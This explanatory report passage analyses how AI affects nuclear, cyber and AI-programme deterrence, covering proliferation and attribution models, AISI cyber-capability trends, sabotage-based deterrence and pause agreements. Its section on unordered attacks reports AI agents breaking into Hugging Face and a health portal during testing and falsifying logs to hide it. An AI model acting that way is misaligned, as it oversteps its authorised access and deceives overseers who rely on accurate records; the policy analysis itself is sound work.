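AI could also change the number of nuclear rivalries. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help states build the bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect them. Language models might replace some of the expertise needed to design a weapon, while AI can search satellite images and trade records for signs that a state is building one. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

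In the model, P is the ability to hide and D the ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins with a clear lead. P then grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120 as commercial AI improves, and D rises in occasional jumps because governments tend to upgrade monitoring only after a scandal. The yearly rate of secret attempts is

0.05 × [1 + 3/(1 + e^(−0.1(P − D − 40)))]

While detection leads, the rate of attempts to start a secret programme is very close to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. It reaches 0.125 when hiding is 40 points ahead and approaches 0.2 when that lead is very large. Allison and Herzog base the starting rate of 0.05 on about ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme. As a rough check, they count two programmes begun and later discovered between 1991 and 2024, or about 0.06 a year. Any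 undiscovered programmes would make the true rate higher.

They then calculate the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

| AI progress | Abilities double every | Constant rate of attempts | Rate rises as hiding gets easier | Rising rate with much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | 16% | Near 0% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
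| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The better detection, three large upgrades within six years, almost eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow but is much less effective if progress is very fast. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. Its starting values and fourfold maximum are judgements rather than measurements. They also report the objection that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as they often have before.

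An undetected attempt to build a bomb adds to the risk of nuclear war if it succeeds, because it creates a new rivalry with its own crises and false alarms. Better detection also carries risks. States that discover a secret programme may attack it, as Israel did when it destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Such an attack can start the kind of crisis that detection was meant to prevent.

### Arms control in 2026

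AI is entering nuclear forces while older restraints are disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement that year. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. There would then be three rivalries between large nuclear powers, instead of the one during the Cold War, and a treaty between two of the powers may no longer satisfy either.

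Countries have made a little more progress on AI itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to always keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use, as an earlier War on the Rocks article noted. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made some public commitment of this kind, but Russia has not.

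The Arms Control Association considers the principle of human control over nuclear launch decisions necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or a way to enforce it. Compliance would be hard to verify, since satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a person or a program makes the launch decision. Even if every state complied, the principle would mainly rule out automated launch and would do little to stop a person from acting on a mistaken AI assessment.

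For that reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out new fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from causing nuclear escalation. It also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, to give leaders more time to check a warning.

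Reviews could lower the hazard and still leave it above a fixed minimum. If software changes added 0.01 percentage points to the hazard each year, and a review every five years removed nine-tenths of what had built up, the hazard from this source would eventually cycle between about 0.006 and 0.056 per cent a year. The half-life would be roughly 2,300 years. That is a very good result, but failure would still be certain eventually unless the reviews kept getting better or the changes stopped.

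### Whether the hazard is constant or independent

A constant hazard is a poor model of nuclear deterrence as AI advances. Generous and colleagues point out that weapons and AI develop on very different timescales. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Nobody knows what AI will be able to detect in 2080, so a risk estimate based on how hard submarines are to detect today could be far too low for the class's final decades.

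Perry World House replies that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces absorb AI, which is slow. Agreements made now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. This is a reasonable argument for using an average rate over the next few years, but it doesn't show that the rate is constant over a century. In Allison and Herzog's model, the rate of secret attempts stays constant only when AI progress is limited. With transformative progress, it climbs quickly towards four times its old level and then flattens out. An average from the years before the climb would badly understate the risk afterwards.

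The years aren't independent either, because a flaw in a warning program stays there until somebody finds it. Suppose a new program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes a 5 per cent yearly risk of war, and otherwise carries a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent. The average risk in the first year is about 0.55 per cent. Compounding that average over fifty years gives a 24 per cent chance of war, but the true chance is about 11 per cent, because nine programs in ten are fairly safe throughout. Governments could reduce that chance by finding the flaw after a harmless false alarm and correcting it.

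AI could also link separate rivalries. If several governments relied on the same commercial model, or on models that tend to make the same mistakes, one misleading pattern in the data could alarm all of them at once. A correction could spread just as widely if governments told their rivals about the fault, but they might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness in their own warning systems.

None of this removes the hazard floor. AI might conceivably keep reducing the risk from false alarms towards zero, if warning systems kept improving and leaders didn't trust them too much. But even with a perfect warning system, Russia and NATO would be just as divided over Estonia, and the risk from crises would remain.

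## Cyber deterrence when attackers and defenders use AI

Cyber deterrence can break down and recover many times, so the share of time it is down is more informative than the chance that it will ever fail. Suppose two states go six months on average before one launches a serious cyberattack on the other, and then take a month on average to repair the damage, stop retaliating and return to restraint. Deterrence would be down about one-seventh of the time.

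The share of time that deterrence is down is

(average time to restore it) / (average time it holds + average time to restore it)

In this example it is 1/(6 + 1), or one-seventh. Over ten years the two states would have about 17 breakdowns and spend about 17 months recovering from them.

Unlike the compounding formula, this one doesn't need a constant hazard. A rivalry might be safest just after a breakdown or most dangerous then, and the long-run share would be the same as long as the two averages were. The share also depends as much on recovery as on prevention:

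| Deterrence holds for | Time to restore it | Share of time down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 14% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 25% |
| 3 months | Half a month | 14% |
| 6 months | 1 day | 0.5% |

If AI made breakdowns twice as frequent, defenders could cancel the effect on this measure by recovering twice as fast. That remedy would not be available after an all-out nuclear war.

A government would need a separate figure for each kind of attack, because a day without email counts the same as a day without electricity in this measure. The compounding argument still applies to any breakdown that is final. If one breakdown in 1,000 escalated to nuclear war, the regime in the first row would have a half-life of about 400 years.

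### Routine intrusion and destructive attack

In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American military networks in an operation later called Titan Rain. They took Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*. The United States traced the intrusion to internet addresses in China but didn't retaliate, because it couldn't be sure who was responsible.

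Governments spy on each other's networks all the time. Deterrence of routine intrusion is almost always failing, and it may be more accurate to say that no deterrence regime exists, since neither side refrains.

States have shown more restraint about destructive attacks on vital systems. The United States, Russia and China don't appear to have blacked out each other's cities. The best-known exceptions come from Russia's conflict with Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017, NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world.

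It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from deterrence. A state may have had no reason to black out a rival's cities, or may be saving the option for a war. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it. If the agencies were right, restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of how China would act in a crisis over Taiwan.

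### Three views of what deterrence can do

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that deterrence is the wrong strategy for routine intrusion. Networks connect every state to every other, and new weaknesses appear constantly, so a state that waits for an attack and then threatens a response will always be behind. Each intrusion may be too small to justify a war, but many together can shift the balance of power. They recommend that states work continuously to disrupt opponents and to find and close weaknesses before those opponents can exploit them. They accept that deterrence can still work against cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack.

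Uri Tor's *'Cumulative Deterrence' as a New Paradigm for Cyber Deterrence* (2017) keeps the idea of deterrence but drops the nuclear standard, under which a single failure is a disaster. Tor draws on Israel's experience with opponents it could not deter completely. Israel responded to attacks repeatedly, hoping each response would make later attacks rarer or milder. Tor treats a breakdown as an opportunity to strengthen deterrence.

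In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye argues that retaliation is only one of four ways to deter a cyberattack. The others are denial through good defences, norms that would damage an attacker's reputation if it broke them, and "entanglement", where an attacker depends on the victim and so would also be hurt by the attack. China, for example, might hesitate to wreck the American financial system because it owns American debt and sells to American customers. Nye compares cyber deterrence to the deterrence of crime, which no government expects to prevent completely.

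Much of the disagreement is about whether responding to an attack makes the next one less likely. Suppose it does, and the quiet period before an attack starts at six months and grows by a month after each response. If recovery always takes a month, deterrence is not working for 14 per cent of the first cycle and 6 per cent of the tenth. If Fischerkeller and his co-authors are right about routine intrusion, punishing it would produce no such trend. The rarity of destructive attacks can't settle the disagreement because it is compatible with all three views.

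### Retaliating against an uncertain attacker

A defender who relies on retaliation has to identify the attacker. In the earlier false-alarm game, the watching state had only one suspect. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study a defender who has several suspects and can make three kinds of mistake.

A defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification). In 2018 the Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm when it reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired. Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet worm while it was damaging the country's nuclear centrifuges, and blamed faulty parts and incompetence. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military networks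 by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It was preparing for possible military action against Iraq at the time, and it sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

In each round of the model, at most one potential attacker gets an opportunity. It attacks if the benefit, measured against the cost of suffering retaliation, exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender then sees a signal and works out the probability β that a particular suspect is guilty. It retaliates if its benefit from punishing the guilty party, y, exceeds the expected cost of punishing an innocent one:

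y > 1 − β

With y at 1/4, for example, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

When a defender can't be sure who attacked it, even unrelated attackers affect each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often themselves. States exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea already had a bad reputation.

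Better detection can therefore weaken deterrence. In an example with made-up numbers, Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia. Israel has an opportunity to attack in a third of rounds, Saudi Arabia has one in another third, and neither has one in the rest. Israel uses four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half. Iran misses a third of all attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi ones. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that Israel did it, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran can be certain that Saudi Arabia did it.

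Now Iran improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look as if they came from Saudi Arabia. If both countries kept attacking at their old rates, only 38 per cent of the attacks that look Saudi would be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli drops to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. The chance of an attack in a given round rises from 43 to 67 per cent, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

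Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In a worked example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but finds it in only a quarter of their attacks. When it sees a suspicious signal without the code, it has more reason than before to think the signal is a false alarm, so it retaliates after a third of these signals instead of two-thirds. North Korea responds by attacking in a third of rounds instead of a quarter.

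Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that the defender can correctly attribute. A secret improvement in the defender's information can't backfire either, since attackers can't adjust to it. The harmful cases seem most relevant to AI tools that detect far more suspicious activity without identifying who caused it.

The defender would also do better if it could commit in advance to a retaliation policy, because it tends to retaliate too little after an attack. But it shouldn't commit to hitting back harder after every signal. In a policy article, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues warn that responding to every attack with "a big cudgel" risks punishing the wrong country and escalating the conflict. They accept that some attacks will go unpunished.

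### How fast AI's cyber abilities are growing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, as it reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

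The trend estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the models before Mythos Preview is left out. But the newest results are close to the limit of what the tests can measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes results comparable but understates what a determined attacker could do with the model.

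In a harder test, models started with a foothold in a small simulated company network and had to carry out a multi-step attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one such network in six of ten attempts, and on another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Neither network had active defences, and AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

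The chance of a serious attack wouldn't necessarily double whenever the time horizon did. A rough formula for the expected number of serious attacks a year is

groups able to attack × yearly chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

If 20 groups were capable of an attack, each had a 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be 0.04 successful attacks a year, or an average of one every 25 years. If AI doubled the number of capable groups, there would be one every 12.5 years. If defenders also used AI to find and repair weaknesses, and this halved the attackers' chance of success, the rate would return to one every 25 years. Greater skill may not change the behaviour of a state that can already black out a rival's cities but chooses not to, because lack of motive and fear of retaliation hold it back.

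The rate of serious attacks could also rise much faster than capability. As an invented example, suppose AI gave the same abilities to 200 criminal or extremist groups that didn't fear retaliation, and each had a 10 per cent chance of attempting an attack each year. Even if defences halved the chance of success, there would be about one serious attack a year, some 25 times the original rate. It therefore matters who gets access to the strongest models, and how quickly.

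AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. Large public defences may take longer to build. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national defence system that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claims that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was arguing for keeping America's lead in AI, so his claim deserves some caution.

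### Attacks that no government ordered

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

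Retaliation can't deter attacks like these in the usual way, because no government decided to carry them out. A government might make a company more careful by punishing it for careless testing, but that is closer to safety regulation than to deterrence between states.

Such incidents could also weaken deterrence of ordinary attackers. Suppose a victim retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. If a rival state is behind 80 of every 100 attacks with certain features, the victim retaliates against it. But if runaway agents add ten attacks that look the same, the rival's share falls to 80 in 110, or 73 per cent, and the victim stops retaliating. The rival then has less to fear and may attack more. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an increase in one source's attacks never makes the other attackers less aggressive, and often makes them more aggressive.

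The three teenagers of 1998 raised a similar problem. Baliga and colleagues argue that the United States might be better off unable to detect attacks by such independent hackers. Losing that ability would not make the hackers harder to deter, and the United States could be more confident that an attack that looked Iraqi really was Iraqi. But nobody would want to ignore a breach of a hospital's computers, so it would be better for the country where the agents came from to tell the victim what happened.

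### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed in principle to do this. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

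Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government. But *Washington and Beijing open a communication channel for "super intelligence" incidents* (Arab48, 2026) reports that the White House document didn't settle how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as planned, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026).

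Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a firm rule like this wouldn't cover a company's agents that escape from a test, since they aren't part of a military operation.

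Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably employ technical staff to handle this. He thought unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would likely be one trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

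A quick and credible warning could shorten a breakdown by stopping the victim from retaliating against a government that had not ordered the attack. If it cut the average time to restore deterrence from a month to a week, the share of time without deterrence in the first example would fall from 14 to about 4 per cent. But a government caught in a deliberate attack could use the same channel to blame a runaway agent. The victim would need evidence it could check, which is harder to find when agents falsify logs. Each side would also have to reveal something about its most advanced systems, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects that information.

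### Changing rates and shared flaws

Because cyber deterrence breaks down often, analysts can test whether the hazard is constant, which nobody can do for nuclear war. A country that suffers 60 comparable, independent attacks in five years can estimate the average rate to within about 25 per cent. If the rate then doubles, the country will notice within a year or so. Destructive attacks on vital systems are far rarer, so analysts have to guess how often to expect them.

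A constant rate is unlikely to last while AI is changing this quickly. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months, and then two models outpaced the new trend. The average rate over the past ten years is a poor guide to a year when many more groups can attack or defenders repair weaknesses much faster.

The assumption of independence has a different weakness. Baliga and colleagues' model can be read as giving each attacker random opportunities that arrive independently of the others'. Even then, attack rates are linked, because a more aggressive North Korea encourages Russia to attack. Adding up separately measured hazards would therefore miss some of the danger from a new attacker.

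Targets are linked too, because so many organisations run the same software. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance a year of a cyberattack that shuts it down. If the attacks are independent, an average of one hospital a year shuts down, and its patients can go elsewhere. The chance that ten or more are hit in the same year is about one in 13 million. Now suppose all the risk comes from a single flaw in software they share, which an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting each year. The average is still one hospital a year, and average downtime is the same if repairs take equally long, but all 100 hospitals shut down together once a century on average.

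Shared software has already caused large-scale failures without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines and hospitals. AI could make deliberate failures of this kind more likely by helping attackers find flaws in widely used programs. Many defenders who rely on the same AI model to check their software may also all miss the same flaw. But shared software also helps defenders, because a single patch can protect all 100 hospitals if they install it before an attacker finds the flaw.

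## Deterring a rival's AI programme

Cyberattacks could also serve as a deterrent. A state that can break into a rival's data centres can threaten to ruin the AI system the rival is building there. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on such threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and think the leading AI powers are already in a MAIM standoff by default.

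Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter bids for superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that lost control of such an AI would endanger everyone, while one that kept control might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The most worrying route to superintelligence is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

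Rivals would respond first by spying, then by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they might openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

Deterring a rival's AI programme is mostly deterrence by denial, since sabotage is meant to make the project fail. This deterrence breaks down when a state goes beyond spying and commits sabotage, which is usually recoverable. But it can also fail because nobody attacks in time and one state wins, and that failure would probably be final.

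Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for a stable standoff. Each side must know that the other is ready to attack and what would provoke it, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments must keep advanced chips away from smugglers, because threats may not restrain extremists. Data centres should be far from cities. Inspectors should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service, perhaps with the help of AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

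States must also leave their projects open to attack. The superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A state that buried one anyway would alarm its rivals long before the site was ready.

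### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't stop a dangerous project it doesn't know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the easiest things to watch (chips, computing power and data centres) are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. It is just as easy to overestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

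Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, many at several sites. Spying also creates suspicion, because secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spy's country catch up.

Even a state with good intelligence needs to know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that an AI system good at programming is also likely to be good at AI research, so a project can approach a recursion without anyone aiming for one. The share of research that AI does may rise smoothly, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. If states wait until the recursion has begun, they may have very little time left. *Refining MAIM* also argues that the plan to demand inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state can't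 credibly threaten to attack until it knows its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to find that out.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These activities are easier to see and stop, but states would also have to give up some useful AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Deterrence also does not always need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. If talks fail to make a state's limits clear, a small act of sabotage can do so. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor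 visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals for inspection and communication would reduce the danger.

The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A national blackout is impossible to miss, even if the threshold for retaliation may be vague, whereas with a recursion both the threshold and the event may be unclear. The last reply is stronger, although it defends a version of MAIM with working inspections, and states don't yet have those inspections.

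Until they do, the stakes give them a reason to attack on weak evidence. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival won, 5 if it attacked a harmless project by mistake, and nothing if it made a justified attack, which would always succeed. The state does better to attack whenever it sees more than about a 4.8 per cent chance that a project is a real bid to win. If it judged the odds correctly, about 19 in 20 attacks made at that threshold would hit a harmless project.

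As with punishment after false alarms in other deterrence regimes, small monthly risks soon add up. If the chance of mistaken sabotage were 2 per cent a month, the chance of at least one mistake in five years would be

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

and the half-life of a record without mistakes would be under three years. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the 2 per cent is only an illustration. It is also unlikely to stay constant, because ordinary AI projects will look more like dangerous ones as they improve.

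How much this matters depends on how the victim responds. If one mistaken attack in twenty led to war, the chance of war over five years would be about 6 per cent. If one in five did, because states had moved from hacking to bombing, it would be about 21 per cent. This supports the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to develop better cyberattacks so that states don't need to use missiles. However, a state that thinks sabotage is low-risk may also use it more often.

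### Whether the sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually tell who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to get through. An attack on an AI project, by contrast, might fail. The victim could rebuild the data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

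MIRI also doubts how much sabotage would achieve. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

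The threat may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A leading state could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

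Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas these criticisms judge it as a system of retaliation. A state only has to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, so it doesn't have to survive a first strike or prove who attacked it. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

Hendrycks and Khoja also discuss an objection from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who argue that a state would lose roughly as much by giving up its project under threat as it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and this would slow it down. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response.

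The first part of that reply changes what success means. If states keep racing while others keep sabotaging them, restraint has already broken down, and the regime resembles routine cyber intrusion more than nuclear deterrence. Slowing a dangerous project may still be worthwhile, depending on how long each attack delays it and how much the attack risks escalation.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how a plan can seem likely to work at each step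 and still probably fail.

### No second strike

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike. The winner dominates the loser if its system works, and both suffer equally if it goes disastrously wrong.

In the simplest version of Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. The prize is worth V to the first one to deploy, the cost of deploying is I, the chance that the system is safe is π, and a disaster costs each state D. The two payoffs are

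first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Being first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

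If π is 80 per cent, I is 8 and D is 100, the suicide region runs from a prize of 10 to 35. With a prize of 20, the first state expects to lose 12 and the second expects to lose 20, so each would rather be first. Doubling the damage from a disaster to 200 extends the region to 60 without making either state more cautious. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits is safe, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

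States that worry about safety may race even harder. If a state thinks its own system would be safe with 80 per cent probability and its rival's with only 60 per cent, it expects to lose 40 by waiting. It would expect to lose only 28 by deploying first, even if the prize were worthless, so it deploys.

The weak point is the assumption that somebody will deploy. If both states in the first example waited and never deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 12. A state that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. Tan accepts that a model of the choice before a race begins can reach this more hopeful result, but says his own model describes a race already under way. The suicide region therefore shows that fear of disaster won't stop a race unless each state also believes the other can't or won't deploy, but it doesn't show that deterrence is impossible.

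MAIM is supposed to provide that belief. It works by pre-emption, which is a fair answer to the lack of a second strike, but a state must then act before its rival succeeds. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both states are far from AGI and to destabilise it near the end. A state that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. With the figures above, the loser would have to receive about 42 per cent to remove any reason for either state to deploy earlier than is in their joint interest. It is hard to see who would enforce this. Delaney doubts that the United States could do anything in advance that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage.

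### A pause with a deadline

States might agree to pause AI development instead of threatening each other's projects. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a verified pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and inspectors look for cheating. If they catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme.

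The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but both keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance by cheating. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months.

A follower six months behind would at first need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. This is because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and there is less left to learn as it gets closer. If speeds are constant, the catch-up time is

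(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. With a gap of 100, a δ of 10 per cent and own progress of 4 a month, catching up takes 12.5 months. If extra chips doubled the follower's own progress to 8, it would take 8.1 months, although the gap hadn't changed.

To find out when this makes an agreement fail, Gan assigns values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the race resumes and both get 1. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

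Suppose inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. A shorter response time thus requires more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. The most they will pay for is m = 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The shortest response time that the agreement can survive is therefore

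0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it in month 18.9:

| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

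The date moves a lot when the terms change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes a month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

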